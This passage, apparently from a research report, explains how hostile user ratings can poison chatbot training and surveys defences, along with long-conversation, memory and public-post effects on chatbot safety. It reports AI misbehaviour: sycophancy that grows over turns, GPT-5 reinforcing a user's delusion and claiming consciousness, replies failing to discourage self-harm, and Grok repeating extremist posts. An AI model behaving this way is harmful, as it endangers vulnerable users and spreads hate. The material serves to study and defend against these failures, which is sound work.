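| User | Correct labels as given | Correct labels if reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Helper who makes 5% honest mistakes | 95% | 5% |
| Diligent troll who reverses 95% of labels | 5% | 95% |
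| Diligent troll who reverses 80% of labels | 20% | 80% |
| Lazy troll who picks 95% of labels at random | 52.5% | 47.5% |

Ilagan used 200 messages and a pool of 50 simulated users, and had five of them, chosen at random, label each message. The method, latent class analysis, sorts the messages into two groups so that each user's labels within a group are as predictable as possible. If Anna and Ben always agree, and Carl always gives the opposite label, then Carl's label is a good guide to Anna's. The method uses only the labels, not the text of the messages, so it takes very little computation.

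This separates the messages into two groups but doesn't show which is unsafe, since the pattern would look the same if Carl were the helper and the other two were trolls. Ilagan assumed the larger group is safe, because any decent chatbot should give safe replies more than half the time.

Ilagan's method did best when 90% of users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels. In that case, a randomly chosen rater is right only 14% of the time, and a majority vote of five raters is right only about 2% of the time, but the method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy. When 90% of users were lazy trolls who answered almost entirely at random, the method was very inaccurate and sometimes did worse than the majority vote.

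Ilagan's method assumes that the larger group is the safe one, so it can go wrong when most messages are unsafe. In SafetyMix's gaslight test, about 110 of the 200 messages would be unsafe, and the method would get the labels backwards. The risk is smaller if users rate only the chatbot's own replies, though Ilagan admits that a small batch could still contain mostly unsafe replies.

He didn't compare his method directly with SafetyMix's filters, and real trolls may be less consistent than his simulated ones. The method also requires a lot of work from users, who each rated about 20 messages, five times as many as they would have if each message needed only one rating. On a live service, it could involve showing users replies from strangers' private conversations.

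A more recent method doesn't need several people to rate the same thing. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, train a reward model and give each rater a trust value, α, at the same time. The chance that a rater prefers the first of two options is

1 / (1 + e^(−αd)),

where d is how much better the reward model considers the first option. If d is 1, a rater with α = 2 prefers it 88% of the time, a rater with α = 0 prefers it half the time, and a rater with α = −2 prefers it only 12% of the time. Training makes α positive for reliable raters, pushes it towards zero for random ones and makes it negative for consistent liars, whose answers the model then reverses.

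This method also cannot identify the right direction from the ratings alone, because swapping good and bad and reversing every trust value would fit the ratings equally well. Hosseini and colleagues therefore assume that reliable raters outnumber hostile ones. When this was true, the method found the right direction in about 99% of their simulated settings. They tested it on simulated control tasks, not chatbots.

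Ilagan, who writes that "trust has to be put somewhere", assumes that the chatbot mostly behaves well, while Hosseini and colleagues assume that most raters are honest. For a popular chatbot, Ilagan's assumption is probably safer during an organised attack, because trolls can open new accounts much more easily than they can make most of the chatbot's replies unsafe.

Other researchers have adapted the idea to language models. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how likely each label is to be correct and how reliable each annotator is, and gives doubtful labels less weight in training. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates reliability from conflicting judgements of the same pair of replies. Comparing judgements suits paid annotation, where a developer can give several people the same task. In a private chat, usually only one person sees a reply, so there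 are no other judgements to compare with a troll's.

### Defences that developers can use now

Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can supply, or giving each additional example less weight. Suppose a developer counts an account's first rating in full, its second as a half, its third as a third, and so on. The 200 hostile ratings in *LLM Hypnosis* would then count as about 5.9 if they all came from one account, but as 200 if each came from a different account. Bursztein warns that such limits encourage attackers to use many accounts, and that people openly trade accounts and IP addresses on black-market forums.

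He also recommends comparing each new version with the old one on the same traffic, and releasing it only if it passes a fixed set of tests made up of attacks and normal examples. These checks would catch a clumsy attack that made the whole system worse, but they would be less useful against the attacks in the experiments, which left general scores almost unchanged. A fixed set of tests can find a backdoor or a bias towards insecure code only if somebody thought to test for it.

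Bursztein was writing in 2018 about spam and abuse. The major chatbot developers don't seem to have published how they sample ratings, how many they accept from one account, or how many they throw away. Before release, OpenAI has people inside and outside the company try to make its most advanced models misbehave. Its A/B tests add little protection against hostile ratings, because trolls can be among the users who try an update and rate it.

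Human and AI review offer better protection, because a user's vote no longer directly determines the training label. A contractor or a second model can mark the racist joke as bad however many thumbs-up it received. Reviewers can miss subtle problems, such as a missing security check in a long program, and some may be hostile, as in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. The two researchers suggest having one annotator write the request and another judge the replies, so that a single person doesn't control both.

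### The honest people whom filters remove

A filter that flags disagreement will also flag users who disagree honestly. If nine users approve of an answer about a medicine and a nurse rejects it because the dose is dangerous, her rating looks like a troll's. Removing it would make the chatbot less safe, even though the remaining ratings would be more consistent.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested methods for removing "spammers", annotators who answer without doing the task properly. Many methods were about equally good at finding spammers, but some were far more likely to remove honest people with minority opinions. The spammers often answered less randomly than the honest annotators, and most of their answers looked much like a good annotator's. Under most methods, removing more people reduced the range of opinions without catching spammers any more accurately, so the filters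 worked best when they removed very few people.

The choice of whom to remove can change what counts as harmful. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed highly inconsistent annotators from an existing collection of ratings. This reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that many of the inconsistent answers didn't reflect real opinions, so the new verdicts may be better. Even so, a developer should have people examine the labels that changed, because adjusting a filter is a safety decision when it changes nearly a fifth of the safety labels.

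Some disagreement also reflects real differences between users. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind this kind of training, discusses whether a developer should aim for the average user, a particular group or each individual. Estimating users' reliability can't settle that choice. If 10% of users find a joke degrading because it is about them, and a filter treats them as unreliable, the chatbot will learn to keep telling it.

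Ghafouri and colleagues suggest testing whether people answer consistently, for example by asking them the same question again later. This would filter out somebody clicking at random but not the nurse. A diligent troll would also pass, so the developer would need questions with an undisputed answer too. Ju and colleagues gave their crowdworkers a conversation whose correct label was already known, and discarded the work of anyone who got it wrong. Honest dissenters should still answer correctly if the question is clear enough, such as whether an open death threat is acceptable. Paid annotators will answer such questions as part of the job, but many organic users would probably ignore them.

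## Change without retraining in long chats, memory and live posts

Filters against trolls protect the data that a developer will use to train the next version, but a conversation can still change a chatbot's behaviour straight away, without changing its weights. The model reads the earlier messages in the chat before it replies. It may also read notes about the user from previous chats, and web pages or social media posts that the program fetches.

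A model picks up patterns from this text, an ability that researchers call in-context learning. If someone has asked for short answers three times, the fourth answer will probably be short too. Bad patterns carry over in the same way. As Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues explain in *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026), the more examples of a behaviour the text contains, the more likely a model is to show it, which is why some attackers fill a chat with examples of harmful answers.

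Models can also take in far more text than they used to. The original ChatGPT could handle 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, or about 3,000 words, so it lost earlier messages after a few exchanges. Some models now accept more than a million tokens.

| Text added to the input | Whose replies it can change | How to undo the change |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier messages in a chat | That user's, in that chat | Start a new chat |
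| Stored memories | That user's, in all later chats | Delete the memories or turn the feature off |
| Public posts | Anyone's, if the program fetches the posts | Stop fetching them |

These changes happen without anyone selecting data or testing a new version. They disappear once the text is gone, so a chat doesn't make the model itself better or worse for the next user.

### Why Microsoft cut Bing's chats short

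In February 2023, Microsoft opened Bing Chat, a search chatbot built on an OpenAI model, to a limited group of testers. According to *Bing Unbound*, the chatbot told a New York Times reporter in one conversation that it loved him, and that he and his wife did not love each other.

After a week of testing, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that Bing could become repetitive or reply in an unintended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft suggested this happened because the model could lose track of which question it was answering and sometimes copied the user's tone. It also said that 71% of testers had given the answers a thumbs-up, so general approval was a poor guide to this fault.

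On 17 February, in another post headed *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft limited testers to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. It said that very long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model", and that Bing would now clear the conversation from the model's input after each session. Only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, and most people found their answer within five turns.

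Microsoft relaxed the limits the following week to six turns per session and 60 per day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*. Digital Trends reported that it raised them again on 8 March, to ten per session and 120 per day. Neither of Microsoft's posts includes data on how often Bing misbehaved in chats of different lengths, so the limits show what the company believed rather than what it had measured.

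Microsoft also wrote that public use was the only way to improve a product like this. The episode fits that claim because conversations with many testers revealed the fault, even though each tester was more likely to run into it the longer they talked.

### OpenAI's warning about long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its safety rules.

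A long conversation can have more influence on the next reply than the training does. Despite what the word "degrade" could suggest, the chat leaves the training stored in the weights unchanged, and the same model could give the correct answer again in a new chat.

Even if safeguards never weakened, a long chat would be riskier than a short one. Suppose each reply has a 1% chance of being unsafe, independent of the others. A chat with ten replies then has about a 10% chance of including an unsafe one, and a chat with 100 replies has about a 63% chance. OpenAI's claim implies that the hundredth reply is itself more likely to be unsafe than the first. To test that, researchers need to compare replies at different points in a conversation.

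### Short tests of growing pressure

*FIGS* (2026) measured sycophancy in conversations with five user messages. Only 6% of the failures were in the first reply, while 31% were in the fifth. Just 1% of the most severe failures were in the first reply. Two alternative prompts made failures rarer, but the remaining ones came just as late.

The users in this test also pushed harder as they went on, adding flattery and new personal details, so the result doesn't separate the effect of a longer conversation from that of more pressure.

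*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found a similar pattern with medical questions. Models gave sycophantic replies 6.99% of the time in conversations with several turns, compared with 2.53% in single exchanges. But the models differed greatly. In the longer conversations, the rate was 14.1% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B and 0.4% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which was also below 1% in single exchanges.

The content of a conversation may affect sycophancy more than its length does. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises an experiment by Prasad, not yet peer-reviewed, with six models and 80,433 trials. Longer conversations reliably raised sycophancy only in the smaller models. Sycophancy depended much more on whether the earlier messages showed the chatbot agreeing with the user or correcting them.

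This suggests that a chatbot that has given in once is more likely to give in again. But people who rely on a chatbot for months have much longer conversations than these. *SPINE* (2026) extends sycophancy tests to as many as 25 turns, with each new challenge based on the model's last reply, and two studies of delusions cover much longer conversations.

### When a long history makes replies safer

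Nicholls and colleagues studied how a long conversation about a delusion affects a model's next reply. In September 2025, one of them played "Lee", a withdrawn and depressed man who gradually becomes convinced that he is living in a computer simulation. GPT-5 went along with the delusion, and by the end of the 116 turns it had taken the name "Anima" and claimed to be conscious.

The researchers then gave this conversation to five models as if each had written the chatbot's side. They sent 12 test messages, on topics such as stopping psychiatric medication or hiding the beliefs from a psychiatrist, with no earlier conversation, after the first 50 turns, and after all 116. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 on several kinds of risky and safe behaviour. The safety score covers challenging the delusion, showing concern, suggesting outside help and calming the conversation down.

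| Model | Safety score with no earlier conversation | Safety score after 50 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (original 2024 version) | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 1.71 | 2.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.96 | 2.79 |

The same conversation made GPT-4o less safe and the two newer models safer. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 to 1.50 after 50 turns, and to 2.12 after all 116. The score for Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose similarly, from 0.90 to 2.08. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history, so its score had less room to rise.

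Conversation history helped the newer models because a single message can be ambiguous. Without any earlier conversation, GPT-5.2 sometimes treated talk of a simulation as philosophy or metaphor. With 50 turns in its input, it urged Lee to talk to a mental health professional. With all 116 turns, it quoted his words back to him as a warning sign and apologised for the chatbot's earlier replies, though GPT-5.2 hadn't written them.

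The experiment used only one invented user and usually one reply per test. The raters didn't know which model they were scoring but did know how much history it had. The averages for the full conversation appear to include three test messages that the researchers used only at that length, so the results after 50 turns allow a cleaner comparison. A safer model might also have stopped the conversation from going this far.

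### When a very long history weakens them

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who reported delusions and other psychological harm from using chatbots. Various models wrote new replies to stretches of up to 20 messages, and another model checked the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour. A separate experiment added earlier messages from the same conversations.

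With 350 more messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm, when the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The researchers also estimated the effect of every 100 extra messages, after allowing for how often the chatbot's earlier replies had shown the same behaviour:

| Behaviour | Change per 100 extra messages |
|---|---|
| Romantic or other relationship talk | Up about 6 percentage points |
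| Delusion-related replies | Up about 4 percentage points |
| Discouraging harm | Down about 4 percentage points |
| Sycophancy | No clear change |
| Helping with harm | No clear change |

Long chats therefore made only some kinds of failure more common. A test for flattery alone would have missed the decline in how often the models discouraged harm.

These results seem to conflict with those of Nicholls and colleagues, since Moore and colleagues found that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, gave more delusion-related replies as the history grew. The studies' different starting points may explain the difference. Nicholls and colleagues began with no history, so the first 50 turns gave the model evidence that Lee was unwell. Moore and colleagues' models already had up to 20 messages of history, and hundreds more may have added little new information while strengthening the harmful pattern. Neither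 team tested this explanation.

*DelusionEval* is also limited by its 18 users and its automatic judge, which had matched human labels 77.9% of the time in earlier work. The researchers selected conversations that had already gone wrong, so the percentages don't measure how often these failures happen in ordinary use. But the users' messages were real, so the study is a useful check on results from conversations that researchers invent.

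Developers may be able to use the history to prevent the decline. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), researchers kept a running score of how much delusion-related language the user used and took it into account when generating replies. This substantially weakened the escalation.

### What ChatGPT remembers about its users

Starting a new chat removes the old one from the model's input, but a memory feature can carry part of it over. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) found 2,050 ChatGPT memories in data donated by 80 regular users, who had requested copies of it under European privacy law.

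Users had explicitly asked for 84 of these, or 4%. ChatGPT had created the other 96% by itself. The researchers found requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some that people phrased differently. A second study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), found that 95.36% of 7,051 memory updates were also made without an explicit request.

About half the memories (52%) contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure when making career decisions. Personal data, as European law defines it, appeared in 28%. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT shouldn't store sensitive information such as health details unless the user asks, but 35% of the participants had health information in their memories. A language model classified the memories, and its labels for personal data matched the researchers' 74% of the time.

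If a chatbot has a note that someone has been depressed, it might respond more carefully when that person asks about sleeping pills. But a note about someone's fear of failure could lead it to praise their bad business plan. Dash and colleagues studied what ChatGPT stored, not how it used the memories.

### Does memory make a chatbot more agreeable?

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied 38 American students who used a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks, sending an average of 90 each. The researchers condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. They then asked five models for advice on ten quarrels, giving them the profile, the full conversations or no personal information.

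The quarrels came from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used in their work on flattery, and forum readers had blamed the person asking in all of them. Jain and colleagues counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't even suggest that this person had done anything wrong. The changes below are their regression estimates, in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
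|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a profile summarising the conversations had a much larger effect than the conversations themselves. The researchers suspect this was partly because the profile came with instructions to personalise the answer. If so, a developer could keep the profile and reduce the harm by rewriting the instructions. Giving a model the same instructions with an empty profile would test this.

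Some models also became more sycophantic after unrelated conversations from a public collection, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These conversations contained nothing about the student, so personal details were not the only cause. The Llama figures are the least reliable, because many of the conversations led the model to write gibberish and the researchers had to exclude them.

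GPT 5.1's result matters most for safety because it shows that a model can have a user's history without becoming more agreeable. But even without context, GPT 5.1 failed to suggest any fault in 41% of its replies.

### Memory as a warning system

OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" in 2026 to use ChatGPT's memory for detecting danger. A separate model writes short notes about earlier warning signs of suicide, self-harm or violence. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern, not to personalise ordinary answers. If a user describes a plan to hurt someone in one chat and asks an innocent-looking question about that person's address in another, the note could help ChatGPT connect the two.

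In OpenAI's internal tests, ChatGPT gave safer replies with these notes. OpenAI reported that in more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a note can affect several later chats. In ordinary conversations, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes.

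Safety summaries and the memory profiles in Jain and colleagues' study both come from a user's earlier conversations, but developers select and use the information for different purposes. Storing more conversations would not by itself turn a profile that encourages flattery into a warning system.

### How Grok came to repeat extremist posts

A chatbot can also pick up material from people outside the conversation. xAI's Grok answers users publicly on the social network X and can draw on other people's posts. On 8 July 2025, it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".

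xAI apologised several days later, in a statement quoted at length in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The company blamed an update to the code around Grok, which it said was independent of the underlying language model. For 16 hours, obsolete code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including posts with extremist views.

xAI's own instructions were part of the problem. One began "You tell it like it is", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* quotes xAI as saying that, as a result, Grok had given "unethical or controversial opinions to engage the user". On this account, X users supplied the extremist views and xAI's instructions made Grok more likely to repeat them.

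Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had put more of the blame on Grok's users. The day after the posts, he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate, PolitiFact reported. His explanation and xAI's may both be true. Grok's own explanation, "an earlier model iteration", doesn't match xAI's statement, and a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is not good evidence.

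xAI froze Grok's account on X that evening, although people could still use the chatbot privately. It then removed the obsolete code and reorganised the system. If its explanation is right, it could stop the behaviour without retraining the model, because the fault was in the input.

To the public, the episode looked much like Tay, with hostile users' views turning up in a chatbot's posts to other people. It shows this can happen even if the model learns nothing from those users. Because Grok answered in public, the episode also reached far more people than a private chat that goes wrong. Fetching posts could make some replies safer, for example when users have corrected a dangerous rumour, but only if the chatbot gives the corrections more weight than the rumour.

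### When temporary changes become permanent

Clearing the input no longer undoes the change once a developer has trained on the conversation. If a chatbot agrees after 300 messages that a user should stop taking his medication, and the developer trains on that reply as a good example, the next version may give the same advice in reply to another user's first message.

Replies from late in long chats therefore need especially careful checking before a developer trains on them.

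Public posts can enter training too. In March 2025, xAI bought X in a deal that let it use the platform's data to develop Grok, according to ARY News. If xAI trains a model on extremist posts, removing the code that fetches those posts will not remove what the model has learned.
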